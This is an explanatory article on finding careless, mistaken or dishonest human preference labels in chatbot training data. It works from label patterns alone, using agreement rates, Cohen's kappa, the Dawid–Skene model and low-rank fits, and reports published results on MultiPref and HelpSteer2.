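# Detecting bad human feedback from label structure alone, without reading the content

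## What is label structure, and what makes feedback bad?

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on human judgements of quality. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses, then marks the response that seems better. Each such task is called a comparison. Annotators include both hired workers and ordinary users who click on one of two answers. Meta disclosed that it used more than a million comparisons for its Llama 2 model, according to *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024).

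Some human feedback is careless, mistaken or dishonest. The most obvious way to find it is a content-aware check, in which a second person or a model rereads the prompt and responses. A label-only check uses only the labels, an identifier for each annotator and an identifier for each item. It looks for patterns in who chose what, how often people agree, and whether their choices contradict one another. Those patterns are the label structure. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method of this kind in 1979, which estimates how often each of several observers errs when the correct answers are unknown.

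### From comparisons to a trained model

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training procedure in three stages. Annotators compare pairs of responses. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then adjust the language model so that its responses earn high scores from the reward model.

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward *r*. To connect rewards with choices, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes as the backbone of reward modelling. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B as

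P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The model predicts a 50% chance that an annotator prefers A when the rewards are equal, and an 88% chance when A leads by two points. Training raises the probability of the labels that annotators actually gave, and each label's effect on the gap between the two rewards is proportional to one minus the probability the model had assigned to that label. When the model correctly favours A by two points, another label for A widens the gap in proportion to 0.12, while a mistaken label for B narrows it in proportion to 0.88, so on an easy comparison like this one, a wrong label cancels about seven right ones.

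Some developers skip the reward model. The best-known method for doing so, Direct Preference Optimization, applies the same formula to the language model itself. The reward of a response becomes a constant times the logarithm of a ratio, which is the response's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under a fixed reference model. A bad label then affects the chatbot directly. Developers with several labels for a comparison commonly merge them by vote before either kind of training. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, object that a 3–2 split then counts as much as a 5–0 sweep.

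### A small label matrix

A label-only check uses the label matrix, a table with a row for each comparison, a column for each annotator, and a label in each filled cell. In the invented example below, the letters P to V stand for responses, each filled cell shows the response the annotator chose, and a dash means the annotator never saw that comparison.

| Comparison | On the left | On the right | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Annotator 4 |
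|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Q | P | P | P | Q |
| 2 | Q | R | Q | Q | Q | – |
| 3 | R | P | P | P | R | P |
| 4 | S | T | T | T | S | S |
| 5 | U | V | U | – | U | V |

A label-only checker uses only the data in this table. Suppose comparison 4 is about the year of a treaty, and only response S gives the right year. Annotators 1 and 2 have then made a mistake and annotators 3 and 4 have not, but the table shows only a two-two split.

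Three objects follow from the table. One is the agreement matrix, which records how often each pair of annotators gave the same label on the comparisons that both of them labelled:

| | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Annotator 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Annotator 2 | | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| Annotator 3 | | | 1 of 4 |

Annotators 1 and 2 got the treaty wrong, even though they look like the reliable pair and annotator 4 looks like the outlier.

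The labels also form a graph of which response beat which, with a dot for each response and an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser. Comparisons 1 to 3 involve the same three responses to one prompt, so their arrows connect. Annotator 1 put P above Q, Q above R and P above R, which is a consistent ranking. Annotator 3 put P above Q, Q above R and R above P, which is a cycle. No set of rewards can reproduce a cycle, because a response that outscores Q must also outscore everything that Q outscores. Comparisons 4 and 5 each add one isolated arrow, which cannot contradict any other. A cycle does not prove carelessness, because sincere preferences over complex material can also be cyclic, as the RLHF Book notes.

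The remaining object is each annotator's own record, which is a column of the table read together with the order on screen. Annotator 3 chose the left-hand response every time, which produced the cycle because P, Q and R each appeared on the left once. Five left-hand choices in a row could still be luck, since a person choosing fairly would make them once in 32 attempts. Fifty in a row could hardly be luck, so checks on individual annotators need long records.

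### What the data must contain

An agreement matrix requires comparisons that two or more people have labelled, and identifiers that stay with the same person across comparisons. The graph requires at least three responses to one prompt, compared in enough pairings to close a loop. Attributing a cycle to one person also requires identifiers. An individual record requires identifiers and many labels per person, and testing whether someone habitually chooses the left-hand response also requires software that shuffles the responses and saves their order. Ghafouri and colleagues add that measuring whether people agree with themselves requires showing them the same items again in a later session, which a dataset's designers must plan in advance.

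Few public datasets meet even the simpler conditions. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, tried to compare groups of annotators in four public datasets but had to give up on two. In PRISM, each conversation belongs to a single participant, so no two people rate the same item and agreement between them can't be measured. The main release of HelpSteer2 averages scores across annotators and doesn't record who gave them.

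MultiPref, from the Allen Institute for AI, comes closest to ideal data for a label-only checker. It has 10,461 comparisons labeled by 227 annotators, although *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of annotators as 189. Each comparison has four labels, two from ordinary crowdworkers and two from experts, whom *ResponseRank* (2025) describes as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. Annotators could call either response clearly or slightly better, or declare a tie, so a cell in MultiPref's label table holds more information than the letters in the small table above.

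MultiPref has four labels per comparison, but because it has 227 annotators, fewer than 2% of the cells in its label matrix are filled. If the work had been divided evenly, each of the 25,651 possible pairs of annotators would have shared between two and three comparisons, which is too few to estimate an agreement rate. Uneven allocation gives some pairs more shared comparisons and others fewer. Huang and colleagues also found that some annotators had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate of their reliability. The preference graph is sparse too, since the 5,323 distinct prompts have about two comparisons each on average, and a cycle needs at least three.

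HelpSteer2 is a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Its annotators scored each of two responses to a prompt on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities, rather than comparing the responses directly. Researchers obtain a comparison by subtracting one helpfulness score from the other. Three people scored each response at first, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, so each response had 3.41 annotators on average. About 1,000 people took part, and Wang and colleagues note that any particular small group of them seldom scored the same material. As part of quality control, the contractor removed the scores of annotators who consistently disagreed with others, a simple check that uses only the labels.

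Zhang and colleagues later released the individual scores, including those from high-disagreement pairs that NVIDIA had left out. This disagreement set has 11,824 pairs of responses and no annotator identifiers. To estimate reliability from it, Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of scores as one annotator, which gave them six "annotators", although many different people's scores appear in each position.

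| Object | What it requires | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 disagreement set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement matrix | Overlapping labels, stable identifiers | Possible, but thin for many pairs | Labels overlap, but nobody can tell whose they are |
| Graph of wins | Three or more responses to one prompt | About two comparisons per prompt | Two responses per prompt, so no cycles |
| Individual record | Stable identifiers, many labels per person | Possible for the busier annotators | Not possible |

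### Six kinds of bad feedback

A label can be bad because the annotator did not report their own judgement of the two responses, or because that judgement was mistaken by the standard set in the instructions. Random clicking, habit, falsification and copying produce labels that do not report the annotator's own judgement, while lack of skill and shared error produce labels that are sincere but wrong.

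A random clicker has no judgement to report. In a 1964 study cited by Ghafouri and colleagues, Philip Converse found that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotation also produces such "non-attitudes", for instance when the content is a routine greeting that gives annotators nothing to prefer. With two options, a random clicker agrees with any other annotator about half the time. Huang and colleagues report that MultiPref annotators marked 293 of their 41,844 labels as random guesses, though someone rushing through the work has little reason to admit guessing.

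Some annotators ignore the content and answer by habit, always choosing the left response or always choosing a tie. If the software shuffles the order of the responses, an annotator who always chooses the left one matches other people about half the time, as a random clicker does. The two look alike in the agreement matrix, but their individual labeling records differ.

Annotators can also give bad feedback because they lack skill, even when they are honest. They read both responses carefully but pick the worse one because they don't understand the subject well enough. Wang and colleagues expected this and filtered out prompts containing computer code, which their annotators lacked the expertise to judge. Unskilled annotators tend to agree with skilled ones more often than chance, but less often than skilled ones agree with each other. This gap may appear in only a few subjects.

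Deliberate falsification means choosing the response one believes is worse. An annotator who does this every time will agree with competent colleagues less than half the time, which is easy to notice, and a checker can flip the labels and use them. But an annotator who does it only on some comparisons, for example those about one company's products, will barely change their overall agreement rate.

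Copying raises agreement instead of lowering it. The annotator takes the label from a colleague or an AI model, and the label may well be correct. But the developer loses the second opinion and counts one judgment as two votes. Annotators 1 and 2 in the small table match on all four labels, and they might be two careful readers or one careful reader and a copyist.

In a shared error, many annotators make the same mistake on the same comparisons. For example, they might all prefer a fluent answer with a false date to a clumsy answer with the right one. The annotators haven't cheated, and their labels look like a consensus.

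Honest disagreement differs from all of these because the annotator reports a real judgement that the instructions do not make wrong. In one MultiPref prompt, the user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is the better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53, and a person who likes detail and a person who likes brevity can each choose correctly for themselves. Annotators may also interpret "helpful" differently, one as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement in both datasets to causes like these. Disagreement is common in MultiPref, where Jha finds that the two experts on a comparison give different labels 50.1% of the time. The Dawid–Skene model assumes that every comparison has one hidden true label, so it treats the minority in such cases as having erred.

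There is also no sharp line between a weak preference and random clicking. People often make up a preference on the spot from whatever catches their attention. Ghafouri and colleagues say that an annotator who would choose A in three contexts out of four has a weak preference, which still carries some information. Annotator 4 in the small table agrees with almost nobody, but chose the right year for the treaty on comparison 4. This annotator could be a random clicker, a poor judge, a saboteur or a person with unusual tastes.

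## What does agreement between annotators reveal?

The simplest label-only check is to count how often two annotators gave the same label on the comparisons they share. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou et al., 2024) puts the consistency between human annotators and domain experts at about 70%. Whether 70% is good depends on how often two people would agree without reading anything.

### Correcting for chance

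Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement, and p_e is the rate expected if both annotators chose each label at their usual rate (left 60% of the time, say) but ignored the content. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

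Suppose two annotators see the responses in the same order and agree on 70% of comparisons. If each chooses the left response half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40. If each chooses left 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa is 0.02 / 0.32, or about 0.06. In the second case, the annotators' shared preference for the left response can explain almost all of their agreement.

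Kappa falls when one side deserves to win more often, even if the annotators are just as accurate. Suppose response A always comes from a stronger chatbot and deserves to win 80% of the time, and two annotators each judge 90% of comparisons correctly. They agree 82% of the time, the same as if A and B deserved to win equally often. But their kappa is 0.53 instead of 0.64, because the formula attributes more of their agreement to chance when both usually pick A, even though A is usually better. A developer can avoid this by randomly assigning the responses in each pair to "left" and "right" and computing kappa on those labels.

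Published kappas for chatbot feedback are mostly low. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang et al.) reports 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2 with its high-disagreement pairs restored. Both figures are weighted kappas for graded labels, which count each disagreement in proportion to the square of its size.

For the helpfulness scores in the main HelpSteer2 release, Wang and colleagues report much higher agreement, which rose from 0.465 to 0.706 and then to 0.791 during the project. Clearer instructions probably account for some of the rise, but so does selection. The team kept only the three closest of up to five scores for each response. After the contractor removed annotators who often disagreed with the others, the team also dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose scores still differed by more than two points. Altogether, these steps removed about half of the annotations.

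Keeping only the labels that agree most can make annotators seem to agree when they don't. If five people choose between A and B by tossing coins, at least three of them will always match, so keeping the three closest labels gives perfect agreement even though every label is random. Five-point scores leave more room for disagreement, but this selection still inflates agreement.

### From agreement to accuracy

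A low kappa between two annotators does not show which one is at fault, because an annotator's agreement rate depends heavily on how accurate the other annotator is. Suppose an expert with an accuracy of 0.9 and two weaker annotators with an accuracy of 0.6 choose between two options and err independently. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the expert agrees with each weaker annotator 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time. The two weaker annotators agree with each other 52% of the time. The expert would agree with an equally accurate colleague 82% of the time.

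The three rates together identify the expert. Subtracting the 50% agreement expected by chance leaves 0.08, 0.08 and 0.02. Each equals twice the product of the two annotators' margins, where a margin is accuracy minus 0.5. The expert's squared margin is therefore 0.08 × 0.08 / (2 × 0.02) = 0.16, so the margin is 0.4 and the accuracy is 0.9. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) uses this calculation to get first estimates of accuracy without an answer key. The same products fill the whole agreement matrix, so a low-rank fit can summarise it.

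Accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 would produce the same three agreement rates. The checker has to assume that annotators are more accurate than chance on average to choose between the two solutions.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed their model for patient records. The model uses all the labels on all the items together, and it allows an annotator to make some kinds of mistake more often than others.

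Each comparison *i* has a hidden true label, which for chatbot feedback may be A, B or a tie. The class prior π_t is the share of comparisons whose true label is *t*. Each annotator *j* has a confusion matrix, whose entry C_j(t, k) is the probability that the annotator gives label *k* when the true label is *t*. An annotator who dislikes committing to a winner might have this one:

| True label | Chooses A | Declares a tie | Chooses B |
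|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Tie | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

Huang and colleagues turn such a matrix into a single reliability score by averaging the three entries on the diagonal, which gives 0.70 here.

The model also assumes conditional independence, so the probabilities of different annotators' labels multiply. If y_ij is the label that annotator *j* gave on comparison *i*, the probability of all the labels on that comparison is

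P(labels on i) = Σ_t π_t × Π_j C_j(t, y_ij).

The sum runs over the possible true labels, and the product runs over the people who labelled the comparison, so empty cells drop out. The user guide for the statistical language Stan describes this extension of the basic model as relatively straightforward. Multiplying these probabilities over all comparisons gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole observed label matrix. The checker looks for the priors and confusion matrices that maximize this likelihood.

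A checker could count each annotator's mistakes from the true labels, or work out the probable true labels from the annotators' confusion matrices, but has neither. Expectation–maximisation (EM) therefore starts from a guess and alternates between the two calculations.

In the expectation step, the checker holds the confusion matrices fixed and computes the probability γ_i(t) that the true label of comparison *i* is *t*:

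γ_i(t) = π_t × Π_j C_j(t, y_ij) / Σ_s π_s × Π_j C_j(s, y_ij).

In the maximisation step, the checker holds those probabilities fixed and recounts everyone's mistakes. A comparison that is 80% likely to be an A counts as 0.8 of an A:

C_j(t, k) = (sum of γ_i(t) over comparisons where j answered k) / (sum of γ_i(t) over all comparisons j labelled)

π_t = average of γ_i(t) over all comparisons.

No round can lower the likelihood, and the checker stops when the numbers settle. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure".

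The expectation step can overrule a majority. Suppose the annotator with accuracy 0.9 chooses A, the two with accuracy 0.6 choose B, and A and B were equally likely beforehand. The first annotator's label multiplies the odds on A by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and each opposing label multiplies them by 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3. The odds are then 9 × (2/3)² = 4 to 1 for A. It would take six annotators with accuracy 0.6, all choosing B, to outweigh the more accurate annotator.

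That is what one wants if the accuracies are right. In practice they come from the same labels, as the earlier table of five comparisons and four annotators illustrates. On comparison 4, annotators 1 and 2 chose response T, and annotators 3 and 4 chose response S, the one with the correct treaty year. To keep the arithmetic short, give each annotator a single accuracy instead of a full confusion matrix, and treat the two responses in every comparison as equally likely winners beforehand. Start by setting each response's probability to its share of the vote. Annotator 1's accuracy is then the average probability of the responses that annotator 1 chose, (0.75 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.67) / 5 = 0.73. Two rounds give these figures:

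| Estimate | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of annotator 1 | 73% | 88% |
| Accuracy of annotator 2 | 75% | 88% |
| Accuracy of annotator 3 | 63% | 62% |
| Accuracy of annotator 4 | 46% | 29% |
| Probability that T is the better response | 85% | 99% |

The procedure now assigns the wrong year a probability close to 1. Annotators 1 and 2 sided with the majority on the other comparisons, which raised their estimated accuracies, and those accuracies then broke the tie on comparison 4. Five comparisons are far too few for serious use, but more data would not correct a shared error if the same highly rated annotators kept making it.

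### Tests against known answers

On tasks with an answer key, the Dawid–Skene model usually beats a plain vote. *Spectral Methods meet EM* compares the two on five sets of labels from crowdworkers. The last two columns give the percentage of items on which each method inferred the wrong label, with EM starting from the majority vote:

| Task | Labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
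| Bird species | 39 | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 10 | 10.3% | 7.1% |
| Dog breeds | 9.1 | 19.6% | 16.7% |
| Relevance of search results | 5.8 | 26.9% | 15.7% |
| Document quality | 4.6 | 34.9% | 30.0% |

The model reduced voting's errors by the smallest proportion on document quality, where it still got three in ten items wrong. That task is the most like chatbot feedback, with 762 annotators and fewer than five labels per item.

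The same paper includes simulations with 100 annotators and 1,000 two-option tasks. When each annotator labelled a random fifth of the tasks, majority voting got 18.9% of tasks wrong and Dawid–Skene got 7.7% wrong. Each task therefore had about 20 labels, whereas a MultiPref comparison has four.

Majority voting does worst when careless annotators outnumber good ones. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013), by Gao and Zhou, compares it mathematically with Dawid–Skene and finds that Dawid–Skene has pitfalls as well as advantages. According to *Spectral Methods meet EM*, Gao and Zhou showed that a majority vote is little better than a random guess when there are many spammers and few experts.

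### Few labels and poor starting values

The number of labels an annotator has given limits how accurately their error rates can be estimated. *Spectral Methods meet EM* proves that the best achievable squared error in an estimated rate for a given true class is inversely proportional to the number of labels the annotator gave on comparisons of that class. A confusion matrix with three rows divides the annotator's labels among three true classes, so the rarest class gets the worst estimate.

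MultiPref has about 184 labels per annotator on average. If someone with a true reliability score of 0.65 spread that many labels evenly over the three classes, the standard error of the estimate would be about 0.035. With ten labels it would be 0.15, and about one such person in twenty would score below 0.4 by chance. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the checker knows the true labels and doesn't have to infer them from three other people's answers. Taking a random subset of the comparisons leaves fewer labels per annotator, so *ResponseRank*, which trains reward models on parts of MultiPref, adds all of an annotator's labels together.

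Short records also produce estimated error rates of exactly zero, which do more damage than ordinary noise. Suppose an annotator labelled only three comparisons and never chose B when A was probably better. The estimated probability of that mistake is then zero. If this annotator chooses B on a new comparison, the product in the expectation step becomes zero for A, no matter how everyone else labelled it.

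A common remedy is a prior, which works like adding a few imaginary labels to every cell of the confusion matrix. With one imaginary label per cell and two options, an annotator who was wrong on all three of their comparisons gets an accuracy of (0 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 20% instead of zero. An annotator who was wrong on all 300 still gets less than 1%. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) uses this type of prior.

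The starting guess matters because the likelihood can have several peaks, and EM climbs the nearest one. The review *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) notes that EM guarantees only a local optimum. A bad start can even lead to a solution in which labels A and B are swapped and most annotators appear to be wrong most of the time.

*The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* started from the assumption that every annotator is nearly always right, and this simple precaution gave a better fit to held-out data than the best of 30 random starts. Majority voting is another reasonable start. In *Spectral Methods meet EM*, replacing it with a more elaborate start, built from statistics on three groups of annotators, lowered the final error on bird species from 11.1% to 10.1% and changed the other four results by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

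The starting value for annotator reliability can affect how well the finished chatbot performs. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that also estimates reliability by EM, but it is content-aware because it checks each label against the preferences of the language model being trained. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a chatbot's answers with reference answers, the trained model's length-corrected win rate was 35.5% with an initial reliability of 0.9 and about 31% with 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55. The uncorrected win rate moved by less than two points.

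### Results on chatbot feedback

Huang and colleagues ran the Dawid–Skene model on the helpfulness labels in MultiPref and the HelpSteer2 disagreement set, with A, B and tie as the possible labels. Annotators' reliability scores on MultiPref averaged 0.646, and most were between 0.5 and 0.8. Most annotators who scored below 0.4 had labelled very few comparisons, so dismissing everyone below that score would mainly remove people with short records.

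The score gives each true class equal weight, however rare it is, so the average of 0.646 does not mean that annotators were right 64.6% of the time. Random guessing among the three options scores 0.33. Someone who never declares a tie scores zero on true ties, so they cannot exceed 0.67 overall even if they always pick the better response when there is one. A middling score may therefore reflect a reluctance to declare ties as much as carelessness.

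On HelpSteer2, the scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699, but they are for six list positions used in place of individual annotators. Extra annotators filled the fourth and fifth positions only when the first three disagreed, so differences between positions may come from harder material rather than worse annotators.

Dawid–Skene also changed many of the labels. It put 29.03% of MultiPref comparisons in the tie class, compared with 12.27% under a plain vote, and 31.90% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, compared with 11.71%. Huang and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that the method identifies ambiguous comparisons where a vote would have forced a preference.

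The tie class may include pairs that aren't really ties, because EM defines the class by whatever best fits the table. Suppose annotators pick the better response with probability 0.75 and the worse one with probability 0.15, and that in the tie class they pick each response with probability 0.4. A two-two split then has a probability of 0.4⁴ = 0.026 under a tie, and 0.75² × 0.15² = 0.013 if A is better. The tie class therefore absorbs split votes, whether the responses are equally good, people's tastes differ, or two annotators made a mistake.

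The method still picked a winner in some split votes. For a prompt about good ways to keep food warm, two annotators preferred response A and two preferred B, and the method chose A. The annotators who preferred A may have had better reliability scores. The class prior could also have decided the result, since A won 59.5% of MultiPref comparisons in the plain vote and B only 28.2%.

Huang and colleagues then trained chatbots on the new labels. They dropped the ties and gave each remaining comparison a weight that grew with the agreement among its annotators, counting reliable annotators more. The base models were Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two small models from 2024, and the training methods were DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) and two variants of it, IPO and SimPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions, the models trained on MultiPref had these win rates against a fixed GPT-4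 model:

| Model and training method | Plain vote | Dawid–Skene labels and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, IPO | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, SimPO | 36.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IPO | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SimPO | 82.8% | 85.2% |

Across all measures on both datasets, 32 of 36 scores rose, and 15 of those gains were statistically significant. The four scores that fell were all Qwen's. The drop from 78.2% to 77.1% is a difference of five or six questions, so it may be noise, but several of the gains are no larger.

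Some of the biggest gains came from avoiding part of the harm that ordinary training caused. For example, ordinary SimPO training on HelpSteer2 cut Llama's uncorrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 31.6% to 12.3%. With the reliability method, that rate fell only to 25.6%, and the length-corrected rate rose from 30.3% to 40.3%.

An ablation that removed one component at a time suggests that the inferred labels mattered more than the weights. For Llama with DPO on MultiPref, the labels alone raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 43.7% to 45.4%, and adding the weights raised it to 46.6%. Weighting without the reliability estimates lowered the win rate to 42.5%.

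A much cruder filter achieved about half of the full method's gain. MultiPref annotators had recorded how confident they were, and removing the 4% of labels marked "not confident" or "random guess" raised the same win rate to 45.2%. The filter helped less on AlpacaEval 2, where it slightly lowered the uncorrected win rate.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from finding unreliable people. Dropping the extra ties shrank the MultiPref training set from 9,177 comparisons to 7,424, a cut of 19%. Training time per epoch fell by about the same proportion. Huang and colleagues credit this partly to cleaner data, but the smaller dataset is enough to explain it. The dropped comparisons were largely ones on which annotators disagreed, and a developer could remove many of those by counting votes, without estimating anyone's reliability.

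On both benchmarks, an AI judge reads the prompt and the responses and picks a winner, so the evidence for this label-only method comes from a check that reads the content. The judge assessed the finished chatbots and never saw the original comparisons, so its verdicts cannot show whether the annotators whose labels the model overrode had chosen the worse response.

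## What does a low-rank fit reveal that agreement rates do not?

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that annotators err independently. If a group of annotators makes the same mistakes, the model gives them high accuracy scores without indicating that the assumption has failed. A low-rank fit can test the assumption, because independent errors produce a low-rank pattern in the agreement matrix that shared errors often break.

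### Why independent errors make a simple table

Code a label as +1 if the annotator chose the left-hand response and −1 for the right-hand one. Let *y* be the true label in the same code, and f_i the label from annotator *i*. The product f_i × y is +1 when the annotator is right and −1 when the annotator is wrong. If p_i is the annotator's accuracy, the average of that product is

s_i = p_i − (1 − p_i) = 2p_i − 1.

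This skill number is twice the margin used earlier. It is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who tosses a coin, and −1 for someone who is always wrong.

Now multiply the labels of two annotators. Since y² = 1, the product f_i × f_j equals (f_i × y) × (f_j × y), so it depends only on whether each of them was right. If their errors are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

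c_ij = s_i × s_j.

c_ij is the rate at which annotators i and j agree minus the rate at which they disagree, so the checker can compute it without knowing any true label. A table of products of two annotators' skills has rank one, meaning every row is a multiple of every other row. For 100 annotators, 100 skill numbers reproduce all 4,950 pairwise values. The checker leaves the diagonal out of the fit because it doesn't follow this pattern, since annotators always agree with themselves.

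The earlier three-annotator calculation then takes a shorter form:

s_1² = c_12 × c_13 / c_23.

Suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of comparisons, 1 and 3 on 62%, and 2 and 3 on 59%. The three values of *c* are 0.48, 0.24 and 0.18. Then s_1² = 0.48 × 0.24 / 0.18 = 0.64, so s_1 = 0.8. Dividing gives s_2 = 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 and s_3 = 0.24 / 0.8 = 0.3. The accuracies are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.65, with no answer key. (The positive square root again assumes a crowd that is better than chance.)

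*A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) builds an estimator on such triplets and proves that no method has a smaller worst-case error, up to constants. That error depends on the three most informative annotators and on the average reliability of all annotators. Good partners matter because the formula divides by c_23, which is close to zero when annotators 2 and 3 are nearly guessing. Even with 400 shared comparisons, c_23 has a standard error of about 0.05. If the checker observed 0.13 instead of 0.18, annotator 1's estimated accuracy would be 0.97, and if it observed 0.23, the estimate would be 0.85.

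Using many triplets can steady the estimate. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) sorts an annotator's colleagues into pairs, applies a three-person calculation to the annotator and each pair, and produces a confidence interval for the annotator's error rate. A developer could dismiss only people whose whole interval falls short of the required standard. In MultiPref, the average pair of annotators shares only two or three comparisons, so most triplets would be useless on their own.

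The derivation above holds however often left deserves to win, but it assumes that each annotator is equally accurate when left is better and when right is better. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, proved a version without that assumption. They replace c_ij with the covariance of the two annotators' labels, which subtracts each person's average label first. They also replace accuracy with balanced accuracy, the average of a person's accuracy when left is better and when right is better. If *b* is the share of comparisons that left deserves to win minus the share that right deserves to win, then

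covariance of i and j = (1 − b²) × s_i × s_j.

The table still has rank one, so the ranking of annotators does not change, but the factor 1 − *b*² shrinks their estimated skills. If the response on one side is better 80% of the time, then *b* = 0.6, and three annotators with a balanced accuracy of 0.90 would appear to have 0.82. Shuffling the responses between left and right brings *b* back to about zero. Subtracting the average also gives annotators who always choose the left response an estimated skill of zero, because their labels never vary and so have zero covariance with everyone else's.

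With many annotators, the checker finds all their skills together by computing the table's leading eigenvector, the list of numbers whose products best reproduce the table. Parisi and colleagues then use those numbers as weights in a vote. They tested the method on 100 simulated predictors answering 600 questions, with balanced accuracies between 0.3 and 0.8. The most accurate predictor ranked first in at least 80% of runs and in the top five in more than 99%.

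### What a fourth annotator adds

Three annotators always fit the formula as long as it gives possible accuracies, because there are three observed values and three unknown skills. A fourth annotator raises the count to six observed values and four unknowns, so the fit can fail. If all errors are independent, then

c_12 × c_34 = c_13 × c_24 = c_14 × c_23,

because each product equals s_1 × s_2 × s_3 × s_4. Suppose annotator 4 has an accuracy of 0.75. The table below gives the six values if everyone errs independently, and again if annotators 3 and 4 tend to make the same mistakes while keeping the same individual accuracies.

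| Pair | All errors independent | Annotators 3 and 4 share errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

With independent errors, all three products are 0.072. With shared errors, the first is 0.288 and the other two are still 0.072, so no set of four skills fits.

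A checker who ranked these annotators by average agreement would get the order wrong. In the right-hand column, annotator 4 agrees with colleagues most often (72%), followed by annotator 3 (67%) and annotator 2 (66%). But annotator 3 is the least accurate of the four, while annotator 2 is the second most accurate.

The failed fit shows that some pair of annotators shares errors, but not which pair. A checker would also see the right-hand column if annotators 1 and 2 shared errors and the four annotators' accuracies were 0.70, 0.65, 0.80 and 1.00. Adding a fifth annotator who errs independently would identify the pair, provided that only one pair shares errors. With larger groups of dependent annotators, the checker needs more independent ones.

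### A group with its own target

Parisi and colleagues also worked out the covariance table for a group of annotators that includes a cartel, whose members all aim at the same set of target answers instead of the truth. Each member matches the target with some accuracy, and members make their errors independently. The covariances then form three blocks. The covariance between two honest annotators is the usual product of their skills. Between two cartel members, it is the product of two numbers that measure how closely each follows the target. Between an honest annotator and a cartel member, it also depends on how often the target answers are correct.

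This table has rank two, so reproducing it takes two numbers per annotator. Parisi and colleagues conjecture that each further independent cartel adds one more. If the cartel's target is unrelated to the truth, the covariance between honest annotators and cartel members is zero. One of the two factors is then zero for honest annotators, and the other is zero for cartel members.

A vote weighted by the leading factor then ignores the cartel completely, provided that the honest factor is larger. The honest factor's size is the sum of the honest annotators' squared skills, and the cartel factor's size is the same sum for how closely its members follow their target. A small, disciplined cartel can therefore have the larger factor. Suppose 67 honest annotators each have an accuracy of 0.65, which gives a sum of 67 × 0.3² = 6.0. Cartel members who follow their target 95% of the time contribute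 0.9² = 0.81 each, so eight of them reach 6.5. The leading factor would then describe the cartel, and the weighted vote would follow eight people out of 75, while a plain majority vote would hardly change.

In the simulations by Parisi and colleagues, the weighted vote did much better than that, remaining nearly perfect with 20% of the predictors in a cartel. Majority voting and Dawid and Skene's maximum-likelihood method, when started from a majority vote, both fell well short. All methods failed once the cartel was large enough.

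A second factor doesn't prove bad intent. Parisi and colleagues applied their method to 17 real datasets, with 33 machine-learning programs as annotators and no cartel among them. On the datasets where the programs erred almost independently, the first factor accounted for more than 80% of the fitted table. On a group of datasets where many programs performed poorly, the first factor accounted for 51.4% on average and the second for 15.0%. On some other datasets, many programs made identical errors because the items fell into clusters. People who share a textbook, a native language or a preference for short answers could produce the same pattern.

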